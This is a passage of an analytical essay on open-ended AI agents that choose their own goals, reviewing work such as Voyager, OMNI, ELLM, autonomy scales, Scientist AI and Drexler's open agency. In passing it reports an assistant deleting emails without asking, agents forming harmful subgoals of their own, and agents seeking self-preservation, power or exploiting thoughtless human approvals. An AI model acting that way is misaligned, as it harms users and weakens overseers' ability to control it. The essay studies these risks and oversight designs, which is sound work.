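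$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

An observer at time $t$ judges the artifact due at $t'$ to be within the limit, but a later artifact, due at $t^*$, exceeds it.

Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so in this formula the observer already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous and can refuse to certify the system that far ahead. It is more frightening if the observer thinks at time $t$ that both artifacts are fine and the later one turns out to be harmful. Sheth and colleagues clearly have such cases in mind when they write about discoveries whose dangers nobody could foresee, but their condition does not describe them. To cover these cases, the condition would have to compare the estimate made at $t$ with the harm that $A_{t^*}$ actually does.

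Systems that are not open-ended can also meet this condition. A bridge that is safe for the next year but not for the next century meets it, and engineers manage that risk by inspecting bridges regularly. If open-ended agents are unusually hard to certify, it must be because their risk changes faster or less regularly than a bridge's.

### From novelty to harm

The definition of open-endedness does not include harm. A program that composes ever stranger music could satisfy it fully and never hurt anyone, so concluding that a system is dangerous because it is hard to predict requires another premise.

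Whether a system breaks the risk limit can depend on how much harm the observer expects from unfamiliar artifacts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an observer considers familiar kinds of artifact harmless and expects an unfamiliar one to do harm $d$ on average. If $u$ is the probability that a future artifact will be unfamiliar, its estimated risk is $u \times d$. Suppose $u$ rises the further ahead the observer looks, and the limit $\epsilon$ is 0.02. If $d$ is 0.5, the system breaks the limit as soon as $u$ passes 4%. If $d$ is 0.01, an equally novel system never breaks the limit, even when every artifact is unfamiliar.

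Sheth and colleagues partly concede this. They write a second version of their condition that replaces risk with a measure of misalignment, and say it is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone" because it also requires a notion of human values. The risk version is not derivable from those two alone either, since the harm function $h$ does not come from the definition.

The size of $d$ depends mostly on what the agent can do. AlphaGo surprised the best players in the world, but its surprises were harmless because it could only place stones on a board. People could also predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves, so unpredictable behaviour can have a predictable result. It is much more reasonable to expect unfamiliar actions to be risky when an agent has access to email, money or a laboratory, because people have designed laws, permissions and tests around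 the actions they already know about.

AlphaGo is another difficulty for the argument because it had a fixed reward and still counts as open-ended. Sheth and colleagues say that the fixed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning gives people some basis for predicting what a system will do, and that open-ended AI lacks this. Their points about missing objectives and shifting values apply well to agents that choose or change their own goals, such as autotelic agents with a vague meta-objective, but less well to an open-ended system whose goal people have set.

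The real-world examples have a similar problem. In one, an OpenClaw assistant deleted emails after losing an instruction to ask first, so the failure was due to memory rather than novelty.

The survey on self-evolving agents makes an argument that relies less on novelty. It describes a "capability ratchet" in which developers and automatic selection both favour more capable versions, so a dangerous tool or permission added at any point tends to stay and combine with later ones. This is plausible when nobody is removing tools or permissions, but it isn't inevitable. People can take a skill away, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island agents, at least if the agent stores it as text and they know where to look.

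### The three-way trade-off

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a trade-off among safety, speed (how quickly the system generates new artifacts) and novelty (how original those artifacts are). They draw the three as the corners of an "impossible triangle".

They state this in two different ways. The weaker claim, that nobody can maximise all three at once, is plausible and holds for most things engineers care about. The stronger claim, that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, would hold only for systems that were already as good as they could be. For example, a better automatic checker might let developers run a faster and more inventive system while catching more of its harmful outputs.

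For now the triangle is a reasonable hypothesis, illustrated by one example. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Fast growth and poor security occurred together, but there is no slower-growing registry for comparison, and the number of skills is a poor measure of novelty. Sheth and colleagues also don't measure the triangle's three quantities or estimate how much of one a developer must give up to get more of another.

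A different three-way impossibility has a mathematical argument behind it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from outside correction, and keep its safety constant. They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution over outputs, $\pi^*$, and the state of all the agents at round $t$ as $\Theta_t$. In an isolated society, the next state depends only on the current one, and a standard result in information theory then gives

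$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The agents cannot learn anything more about human standards by talking among themselves.

This inequality allows the information to stay the same, so it does not prove that safety must decline. The decline comes from sampling, because in each round the agents train on a limited number of their own outputs, which may not include a rare but important behaviour. A safe response that the agents give 0.1% of the time has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and if it doesn't appear, training does nothing to maintain it.

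The result also depends on the agents being totally isolated, so the argument doesn't apply if people regularly correct them. Most of the agents that set their own goals are not isolated, because people can edit their prompts, goals and rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore give a good reason to keep making such edits, but no reason to think that steering will fail.

### Replies to the case for concern

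Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination in controlled experiments does not show that agents will regulate themselves over long periods, and that group dynamics can make failures worse. They are answering some researchers who expect groups of open-ended agents to become cooperative without anybody imposing rules on them. Sheth and colleagues seem right, because agents could cooperate well on something that people do not want.

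Others point out that open-ended search makes AI more robust by generating varied attacks and difficult cases, which developers can use to find and fix a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures outside the range anyone has tested. Both can be true. A search for prompts that break a chatbot can run in a laboratory and produce only text for researchers to read, so its success is weak evidence about agents that are free to act.

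A more pessimistic objection is that safety constraints will either fail or remove everything that makes open-ended systems useful. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early safety analysis rather than broad limits on development. This addresses the concern about too much caution, but not the concern that the constraints won't work.

The most interesting reply is that a system is open-ended for people only while they can follow it, so they must be able to keep learning from any system that stays open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat this learnability as a minimum requirement for any system worth building, because people cannot give informed guidance about things they don't understand.

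This is a sensible design goal but weak reassurance, because a system can keep running after it stops meeting the definition. Whether it meets the definition also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues note that an average Go player eventually stops learning from a superhuman program, while an expert can still follow it. A system might remain open-ended for a few specialists long after everyone else had stopped being able to follow it.

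Learnability doesn't guarantee that even the specialists will keep up. In the earlier example, where the loss was $T - t$, the next artifact always had a loss of 1. But a loss of $T^2 - t^2$ also meets the conditions for novelty and learnability, and with it the losses of successive new artifacts rise from 3 to 5 to 7. The observer learns at every step, yet each new artifact is more surprising than the last. Frequent safety checks would work much better in the first case than in the second, but the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

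People can learn from a system without knowing everything it might do. Hughes and colleagues mention adversarial strategies that beat superhuman reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Finding these strategies took a search aimed at making the programs lose.

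## The case that language models keep self-chosen goals close to human values

An unpredictable agent would be much less alarming if its surprises stayed within the range of what people already do and care about than if they came from random exploration. Some researchers expect language models to keep an agent within that range, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

People write constantly about what they want, how to do things and what bores them. A model that can predict this text has to learn a good deal about which activities make sense and are worth the effort. If it then proposes goals for an agent, a person should recognise most of them as worth doing, even though no person chose them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, write that large models "already internalize human concepts of interestingness". Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining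 in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, argue much the same about common sense and cultural conventions. The idea also has roots in psychology. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) draws on a literature about language and thought that goes back to the 1934 book *Thought and Language*.

Zhang's three co-authors, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, had all worked on POET and knew the problems with the alternatives. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching random static. Rewarding learning progress avoids that, but the agent can still endlessly arrange silverware in slightly new patterns, because it can learn each one. Researchers have tried many formulas for interestingness, and agents keep finding trivial ways to score well on them. Zhang and her co-authors hoped that a language model would recognise an interesting task without a formula,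 as people do.

### Three claims in one

"Close to human values" could mean that people can understand the goals, would choose them, or would approve of them. Anyone can understand "collect seven pieces of wood" as a follow-up to "collect six pieces of wood", but hardly anyone would choose to practise it. People may approve of a machine pursuing goals they would never choose for themselves, such as checking a million invoices for errors.

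Some goals are easy to understand and very popular but still wrong for the situation. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) mentions Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Weight loss is one of the most common goals people write about, so keeping the chatbot's suggestions close to human text would not have helped.

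Training on human text best supports the claim that people will understand the goals a model sets itself. A model that learned its vocabulary from people will usually describe its goals in terms they know, at least before further training changes its wording. The claim that it will choose goals that reflect people's interests has less support, because the model must also act on what it knows about those interests. The claim that people will approve of its goals has the least support. People write about fraud and revenge as well as cooking, so the model also learns about plenty of goals that most people would not want an agent to pursue.

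### Suggesting goals and filtering them

Du and colleagues tested their method, ELLM, in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. ELLM uses a language model to suggest goals while the agent plays. At each step, the model receives a description of what the agent can see and a list of verbs, followed by the question "What do you do?" If a tree is in view, the model might suggest chopping it.

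The agent then acts, and a captioner describes in words what it did. A second, smaller language model turns the caption $c$ and each suggested goal $g_i$ into vectors, $E(c)$ and $E(g_i)$. The method measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction and takes the best match:

$$\Delta = \max_i \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_i)\rVert}$$

The agent receives $\Delta$ as its reward if $\Delta$ is above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. It can therefore earn a reward for "chop down the tree" when the suggestion was "chop a tree", without anyone writing a reward function for tree-chopping. Du and colleagues also removed goals that the agent had already achieved in the same episode, which proved essential.

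ELLM, which uses a language model to suggest goals to an agent, was tested in a harder version of the game Crafter. This version added commands that might be useless or absurd, such as eating a zombie. ELLM unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Methods that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an oracle that knew the valid goals unlocked nine. This is good evidence that a language model can direct exploration towards useful behaviour.

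About 65% of the suggestions were sensible, achievable and suited to the situation, while 16% went against common sense. That second share was 32% among the goals that earned the agent a reward, probably because an agent can't collect a reward for something impossible but can sometimes carry out a silly suggestion.

The model's suggestions also never included making a wooden pickaxe, a key skill in the game, so the agent had no incentive to learn it. Omissions like this are a problem for human oversight too, because someone reading a list of proposed goals can easily spot an absurd one but has to know the game well to notice that something important is missing.

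*OMNI* uses the language model as a filter. The system measures learning progress on each task as the difference between the agent's recent success rate and a slower-moving average of that rate, and it samples tasks with more progress more often. Based on what the agent can already do, the language model marks the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, and the system multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

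Suppose an agent is progressing equally fast on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. The filter would cut the share of practice it spends on boring tasks from 86% to about 0.6%. The boring tasks stay on the list, and a person could restore one by changing its weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing practice tasks in Crafter, in a grid world called BabyAI and in a simulated 3D kitchen. These are the median numbers of tasks that the agents learned:

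| Setting | Random choice | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, filtering tasks with GPT-3 helped the agents learn more of the boring tasks as well as the interesting ones. But the researchers decided which tasks were boring and made them by changing numbers, as in "collect 7 wood". In further tests they used combinations of existing tasks and synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). The GPT-3 filter did nearly as well as an oracle that used the researchers' labels, so it could evidently recognise repetition. Few people would dispute those labels, but it is much easier to recognise that collecting a seventh piece of wood is dull than to know which of two quite different projects people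 would find worthwhile.

The kitchen result is weaker evidence about interestingness. GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them, while the comparison agents practised randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. The gap between 13 and 2 could come mostly from GPT-4 proposing tasks that the agent could do.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI that also generates its environments as code, the language model proposes a task after seeing a small batch of related ones. A second call to the model then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. Both steps use only part of the archive because it is too long for the model to read all at once. The separate check is useful because models are often better at judging an idea than at coming up with one.

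### Do models choose what people would choose?

Unlike those experiments, a study by Molinaro and colleagues compared language models' choices with those of 175 people who were free to do what they liked in a computer game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions to attempt, picked its ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe had worked. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes shared a hidden structure, so learning one could help with another.

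After 12 practice turns, players had 144 turns to attempt whatever they wanted. Then they took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely for its own sake. Most people worked out the recipes gradually and then rehearsed them in rotation.

Five language models played a text version, 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, is a model that its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The table gives averages, and its test scores cover the six original potions:

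| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes while choosing freely | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Correct recipes in the test | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Share of easy, two-ingredient goals | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Chance of repeating the last goal | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
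| Entropy of goal choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

The entropy in the last row measures how evenly a player spread their choices over the six potions. Its maximum is $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. The exponential of the entropy, which Colas and colleagues used to measure the variety of LMA3's goals, is about 5.3 potions for people and about 1.1 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed it repeatedly. It got 87% of its free turns right but only 22% of the test, not much better than a player who knew one recipe out of six. Qwen3 behaved similarly. In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose the first potion on the list, and it kept attempting that potion although it almost never succeeded. Its share of easy goals was close to either zero or one in most runs, probably depending on which kind of potion was listed first, so the close match between its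 overall share and people's is misleading.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It repeated goals and chose easy ones about as often as people did, though its choices were a little less varied, and it learned the recipes far better. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the entropy of its goal choices, a measure of their variety, to 1.70, which was no longer significantly different from people's. But it then repeated its last goal only 30% of the time, against 54% for people, and rotated through the potions more than twice as often as people did.

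Reasoning made GPT-5's choices slightly narrower, and so did a prompt telling it to act like the students in the original experiment. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words made little difference to the models' goals. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played through a website that matched the one people had used, and it still tended to repeat the same goals, even when it was failing at them.

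This is strong evidence that human-like choices do not follow automatically from training on human text. It is weaker evidence against *OMNI*, because the prompts differed. The potion study explained the rules and asked which potion the model would like to create, without telling it to explore. *OMNI* asked its model for "as many interestingly different skills as possible". A model might be able to identify what people find interesting but not use that ability unless prompted to. The six-potion game is also much simpler than the settings in which open-ended agents work, and other models may behave differently.

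In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) let people make up their own tasks, because people choosing a potion cannot invent anything. They asked 176 people to imagine being in a room with several ordinary objects and to think of ways to pass the time. For some participants, the room also contained another person. GPT-4o did the same exercise, either with no further information or with a particular participant's values and thinking style.

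When another person was in the room, 58% of the tasks people suggested involved more than one player, such as pillow fights and guessing games. For GPT-4o, the share was 29%, or 24% when the model had a participant's psychological profile. GPT-4o's tasks were also less physically and more mentally demanding. About a third of people's tasks were relaxation or household activities, compared with 3% to 5% of the model's. GPT-4o suggested musical activities much more often, such as playing the kalimba, a thumb piano.

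An agent that took its goals from this model might become skilled at composing tunes while rarely practising the chores people would want a household robot to do. But Lu and colleagues tested only one model, now an old one, so they go too far when they infer a fundamental gap between human thinking and language models in general. Their result does show that describing someone's values in a prompt may not be enough to make a model choose as that person would.

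In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models, "You have no external task and can do what you want", and gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agent set itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in the other seven.

One agent running on OpenAI's o3 model designed a version of an ant-inspired search algorithm in which some trails repel the ants, wrote a program to test it, and found bugs by reading the code. Another, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. People can easily understand these goals, but the study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have chosen them.

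The differences between models are more informative. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider used settings that made the models' outputs less random than usual, so some of this consistency is unsurprising. But all these models presumably learned from similar human text, and they still chose very different activities. The later stages of training and the wording of the prompt probably matter a great deal. Szeider's prompt told the agents that they existed in cycles and would write private notes to themselves, which might well encourage introspection. Cloos and colleagues' island agents, whose instructions stressed curiosity, spent much of their time building and playing instead.

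### Would people approve?

Matching human choices is not always desirable, as Molinaro and colleagues point out. In another of their experiments, a game about filling fishing nets, people often stuck with one kind of catch after it would have been better to switch. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted in this mistake about as much as people did. In the potion game, Gemini learned nearly every recipe. Few people managed this, but many would probably like an agent to do it.

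Lu and colleagues asked 75 raters to judge tasks without knowing who or what had written them, and the raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than people's. A model can evidently suggest tasks that people like more than their own, even when those tasks differ from what people would have come up with. The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4o, because it included only the model's first task for each profile but all of people's tasks, and each person had to think of at least three. Raters may also find a task fun to read about without wanting an agent to pursue it.

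An earlier test came closer to measuring human approval. In Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies misplaced objects, and the correct places are based on where people said things belong. Du and colleagues asked a language model whether each object should go in each possible place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, depending on the room, but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, and people probably disagree about such cases too.

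A model that rejects most bad goals can still let many through if most of the options are bad. Suppose a tidying robot can put an object in one right place or 19 wrong ones, and its model rejects 90% of the wrong places. The model will accept about two wrong places on average, and at most one right one. An open-ended agent has far more possible goals than the robot has places to put an object, so a filter that looks accurate in a test could still pass many goals that people would reject.

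Zhang and colleagues expect that if developers train a task generator to produce whatever a language model calls interesting, the generator will eventually find tasks that the model rates highly but people do not. They suggest collecting human judgements of the tasks and using them to keep correcting the model, much as developers already use human feedback to train chatbots. Because these judgements would only cover how interesting the tasks are, developers would also have to ask people which of the interesting tasks an agent should leave alone.

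## The case for limiting how far agents choose their own goals

Some researchers would rather have people choose an agent's goals than rely on a language model's sense of what matters. The amount of control people keep can vary widely. They might dictate every step, specify the end result and leave the method to the agent, or give it a vague one-sentence instruction and read the log afterwards. How restrictive a proposal is depends on which of these it allows.

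### A scale of goal autonomy

A single agent can operate at several points on this scale. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a building game with no set ending, under the directive to "discover as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 proposes each task based on the directive, the agent's surroundings and the tasks the agent has already completed or failed. It then writes a program to carry out the task, and a separate GPT-4 call judges the result. The agent saves programs that work in a library for reuse. If it is still stuck after four attempts, it moves on to a different task.

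People could choose the tasks instead of Voyager by splitting a building project, such as a house, into small steps for it to complete. The agent was just as capable, but people made more of the decisions.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with AutoGPT, a popular tool that takes a goal from a person and splits it into subgoals. They also mention an earlier Minecraft agent, by Kanitscheider and colleagues, that chose what to practise based on its success rates, but only from a list of items that people had drawn up. Together with two agents from earlier sections, these systems cover the whole scale:

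| Who decides | Example | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets the goal and the subgoals | Voyager building a house | Each subgoal before the agent starts on it |
| A person sets the goal and the agent sets the subgoals | AutoGPT | The goal in advance, and whether each subgoal serves it |
| A person fixes the possible goals and the agent picks among them | Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft agent | Every possible goal in advance, and how often the agent picks each one |
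| A person gives only a broad directive | Voyager exploring by itself | The directive, each task once the agent proposes it, and the results |
| The agent writes its goals and judges its own success | LMA3 | The prompts, and samples of the goals and verdicts |
| The agent can change whatever generates its goals | Nachkov and colleagues' agent comes closest | Whether the prompts, code and memory still match a copy kept elsewhere |

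The rows don't correspond exactly to levels of risk. An agent that picks from a fixed list of harmless tasks may surprise people less than one that invents its own steps towards a goal they chose, because people can read the whole list in advance.

The distinction between Voyager and LMA3 is also not sharp, since GPT-4 judges Voyager's tasks too. But Voyager's directive lets people check its progress independently by counting the different items it has found. It found 63 in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. LMA3's instruction to find interesting goals has no such measure.

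The last row is mostly hypothetical. Nachkov and colleagues ran their agent in the folder that held its own program and let it read and write files. When they asked it to predict the user's next query, it found the program, saw that the queries were stored in a list, and answered correctly. Their design also allows the agent to replace a user's task with another. The agent therefore had most of what it would need to change how it generated goals, but Nachkov and colleagues report no case of it doing so, and it didn't seem to recognise the code as its own.

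### What published scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Most recent scales for AI agents also grade how closely people supervise a system's actions, but they cover who chooses its goals in much less detail.

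*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

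Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, so a person chooses the goal even at the highest level. An agent that answered this request without any help would be at the same level as Voyager exploring by itself, although only Voyager chooses its own tasks.

They argue that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. The same argument applies to goals. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can likewise require it to work on goals that people set.

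Morris and colleagues proposed another set of levels in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with those of Feng and colleagues. This set includes goals at its "collaborator" level, where people and AI coordinate goals and tasks. But a single level that covers both can't distinguish between most of the rows in the table above.

Other scales focus on different abilities. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky, in which an agent reaches the fourth level when it can recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. This ability matters for safety, but an agent could know its limits and still choose goals nobody wants. The top level in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent to delegate limited authority to other agents. This comes closer to goal choice, since an agent that delegates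 work to others sets goals for them, even if a person set its own.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, takes one of the most restrictive positions. It grades agents by how much the model controls how the program runs. At the lowest level, the software only displays what the model writes. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, then which tools to use, then whether to keep going. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

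This ranks agents very differently from the scale of goal autonomy. Their sample code for the top level starts from a user's request, so an agent could count as fully autonomous while working only on goals people gave it. LMA3 writes its own goals but can only issue kitchen commands, so it would rank lower. A ban on fully autonomous agents in this sense would not stop agents from choosing their own goals.

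Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. Their strongest argument is about security. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create security holes that its developers didn't foresee.

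They conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis, which finds that agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy and that accurate ones can save more time. They sort benefits and risks into patterns but don't measure the size of either, so they cannot show that the risks of the move to full autonomy outweigh its benefits.

Much also depends on what "predefined constraints" means. Voyager writes and runs its own code, but that code only controls a character in Minecraft. The position is much easier to accept if it means that nobody should build agents that can write code to get past the limits people set. It would then leave room for agents that choose their own goals within those limits. Supporters of human-level AI argue that it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that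 people should keep some control over such a system too, which is compatible with wanting those benefits.

One example cited in support of such limits is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human checks before irreversible actions, but it is less relevant to who should choose goals, because the warning computers had exactly the purpose people had given them.

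### A predictor without goals

A more radical proposal is to build powerful AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances.

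It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about the causes of what people have observed, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging the predictions of those theories. If $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory, $X$ a question and $Y$ a possible answer, then

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

A theory's weight, $P(T \mid D)$, is high if the theory fits the data and takes few words to state. Bengio and colleagues want the system to average over all plausible theories so that it doesn't become overconfident in one of them.

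Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but a proposed goal has a 1% chance of causing serious harm under the first and a 30% chance under the second. The Scientist AI would average these to 15.5% and reject the goal if people had set a limit of 5%, while a system that had settled on the first theory would accept it. Bengio and colleagues propose to start with a guardrail of this kind that estimates the worst that could come of fulfilling a user's request. Developers could apply the same check to goals that an agent proposed for itself.

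Bengio and colleagues also doubt that training on human text will keep an agent's goals acceptable, because they expect a model that imitates people to pick up self-preservation and power-seeking along with other human behavior. Their proposed Scientist AI would instead treat text as evidence to explain, and would learn to distinguish what people claim from what is true.

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit, whose paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the design. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have no incentive to influence events. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, the predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and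 nothing in the training encourages this. The argument is a good reason to take the design seriously, but its result holds only under the stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

A person could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and reporting back what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that laws and treaties would have to help prevent it.

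One proposal for open-ended research is to use the system's predictions to help design experiments, so that science would not need goal-seeking agents. But if a program saves people time by automatically selecting the questions likely to yield the most information, the combined system chooses its own research goals even though the predictor has none.

### Proposing, judging and acting as separate jobs

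Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, would let AI systems pursue goals but divide up the work. In his "open agency" model, people give goals as prompts to generative models, which produce many different plans. Independent critics help select among the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Other systems monitor the results and help people revise the plan. Drexler intends the model for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thinks a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as driving.

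The model suits open-ended exploration, because the systems that generate plans can be very inventive if people and critics discard most of what they produce. The model should also make goals easier to change. A planner that receives its goal in a prompt has no lasting goal to defend, so people can write a new prompt.

Voyager already has a simple version of this division, with separate GPT-4 calls for proposing tasks, writing code and judging success. Judging mattered for performance as well as oversight, since removing it cut the number of items the agent discovered by 73%. But GPT-4 made mistakes in each role. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, and as the judge it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

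Drexler says one large model could in principle fill every role, but his safety argument relies on diverse and independent checks. Separate calls to the same model, as in LMA3, are a weak check and might even work together against the people in charge. Developers would probably need different models, or people, in at least some of the roles.

His argument also relies on language models producing text without seeking goals of their own. That is a fair description of a model trained only to predict text, but Bengio and colleagues note that later training, especially reinforcement learning, usually makes these models more goal-directed. A planner trained this way might favour plans that serve goals other than the one in its prompt.

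### Could exploration survive if people approved each goal?

Voyager offers the closest thing to evidence on this question. When Wang and colleagues replaced its task proposer with a random one, the number of items it discovered fell by 93%, partly because the agent attempted hard tasks too early. A list of tasks written by people also did worse than GPT-4's proposals. Wang and colleagues explain that the list took a lot of expertise to write and couldn't respond to the agent's situation.

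Having a person approve or reject GPT-4's proposals avoids both problems, because GPT-4 still invents the tasks and takes the agent's situation into account. Wang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but the workload would have been manageable. Their main experiment ran for 160 rounds of prompting, so it involved at most 160 tasks, which a person could have reviewed in under an hour at 20 seconds each. At the same rate, LMA3's roughly 9,000 goal descriptions would have taken about 50 hours.

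Reviewers may also stop paying attention long before then. Feng and colleagues worry that users whose only role is to approve will start doing so without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could use this to gain more autonomy. They give the example of an agent that can earn money for itself as soon as its user clicks "approve", which may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Screening goals for harm seems to limit exploration much less than screening them for usefulness. Reviewers who reject goals that seem pointless will throw away many stepping stones, but most should survive if reviewers reject only goals that seem harmful. An attempt to make a copper sword, for example, wastes a little time but hurts nobody. However, screening for harm will miss goals that are dangerous only in combination.

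Another option is to let the agent explore freely somewhere safe and have people set its goals afterwards. Wang and colleagues placed Voyager in a new Minecraft world and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library of skills from its earlier exploration, it still succeeded in 11, but needed about 30 rounds of prompting on average rather than 19. The library also helped AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four. Skills that an agent learns while pursuing its own goals can evidently help it achieve goals that people set. As with SIMA 2, though, the experiment had no comparison agent that had practised tasks chosen by people.

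### Does a human-set goal make an agent safe?

Many of these proposals rely on people setting the overall goal, which Bengio and colleagues argue is not enough. People may describe a goal badly, or an agent may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Even with the right goal, a capable agent may adopt subgoals such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these are useful for almost any task.

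METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident at Hugging Face the month before, in which OpenAI agents with an assigned task formed harmful subgoals of their own. We can't judge from one incident how common this is, but it shows that a human-set goal does not guarantee safety.

The incident also suggests that people who want to limit goal autonomy should focus at least as much on agents in the second row of the table, which set their own subgoals after a person sets the goal, as on agents like Voyager. Most ordinary AI agents belong in that row. Limits on an agent's tools, time and money can contain bad subgoals that nobody noticed in advance, and they work the same way whoever chose the main goal.

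A human-set goal still helps, because people can compare the agent's behaviour with it. An agent that breaks into a computer while writing a report on the economy has clearly gone beyond its task. If its only instruction were to discover as many different things as possible, the break-in would arguably count as progress.

Limits on an agent's goals can be much looser when its actions have no effect outside a simulation. Feng and colleagues think even their highest level of autonomy may be justified in a closed environment. Wang and colleagues describe Minecraft as safe and harmless, but say that anyone who used Voyager's methods on a physical robot would need to add safety constraints.

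## Whether self-generated goals stay readable to people

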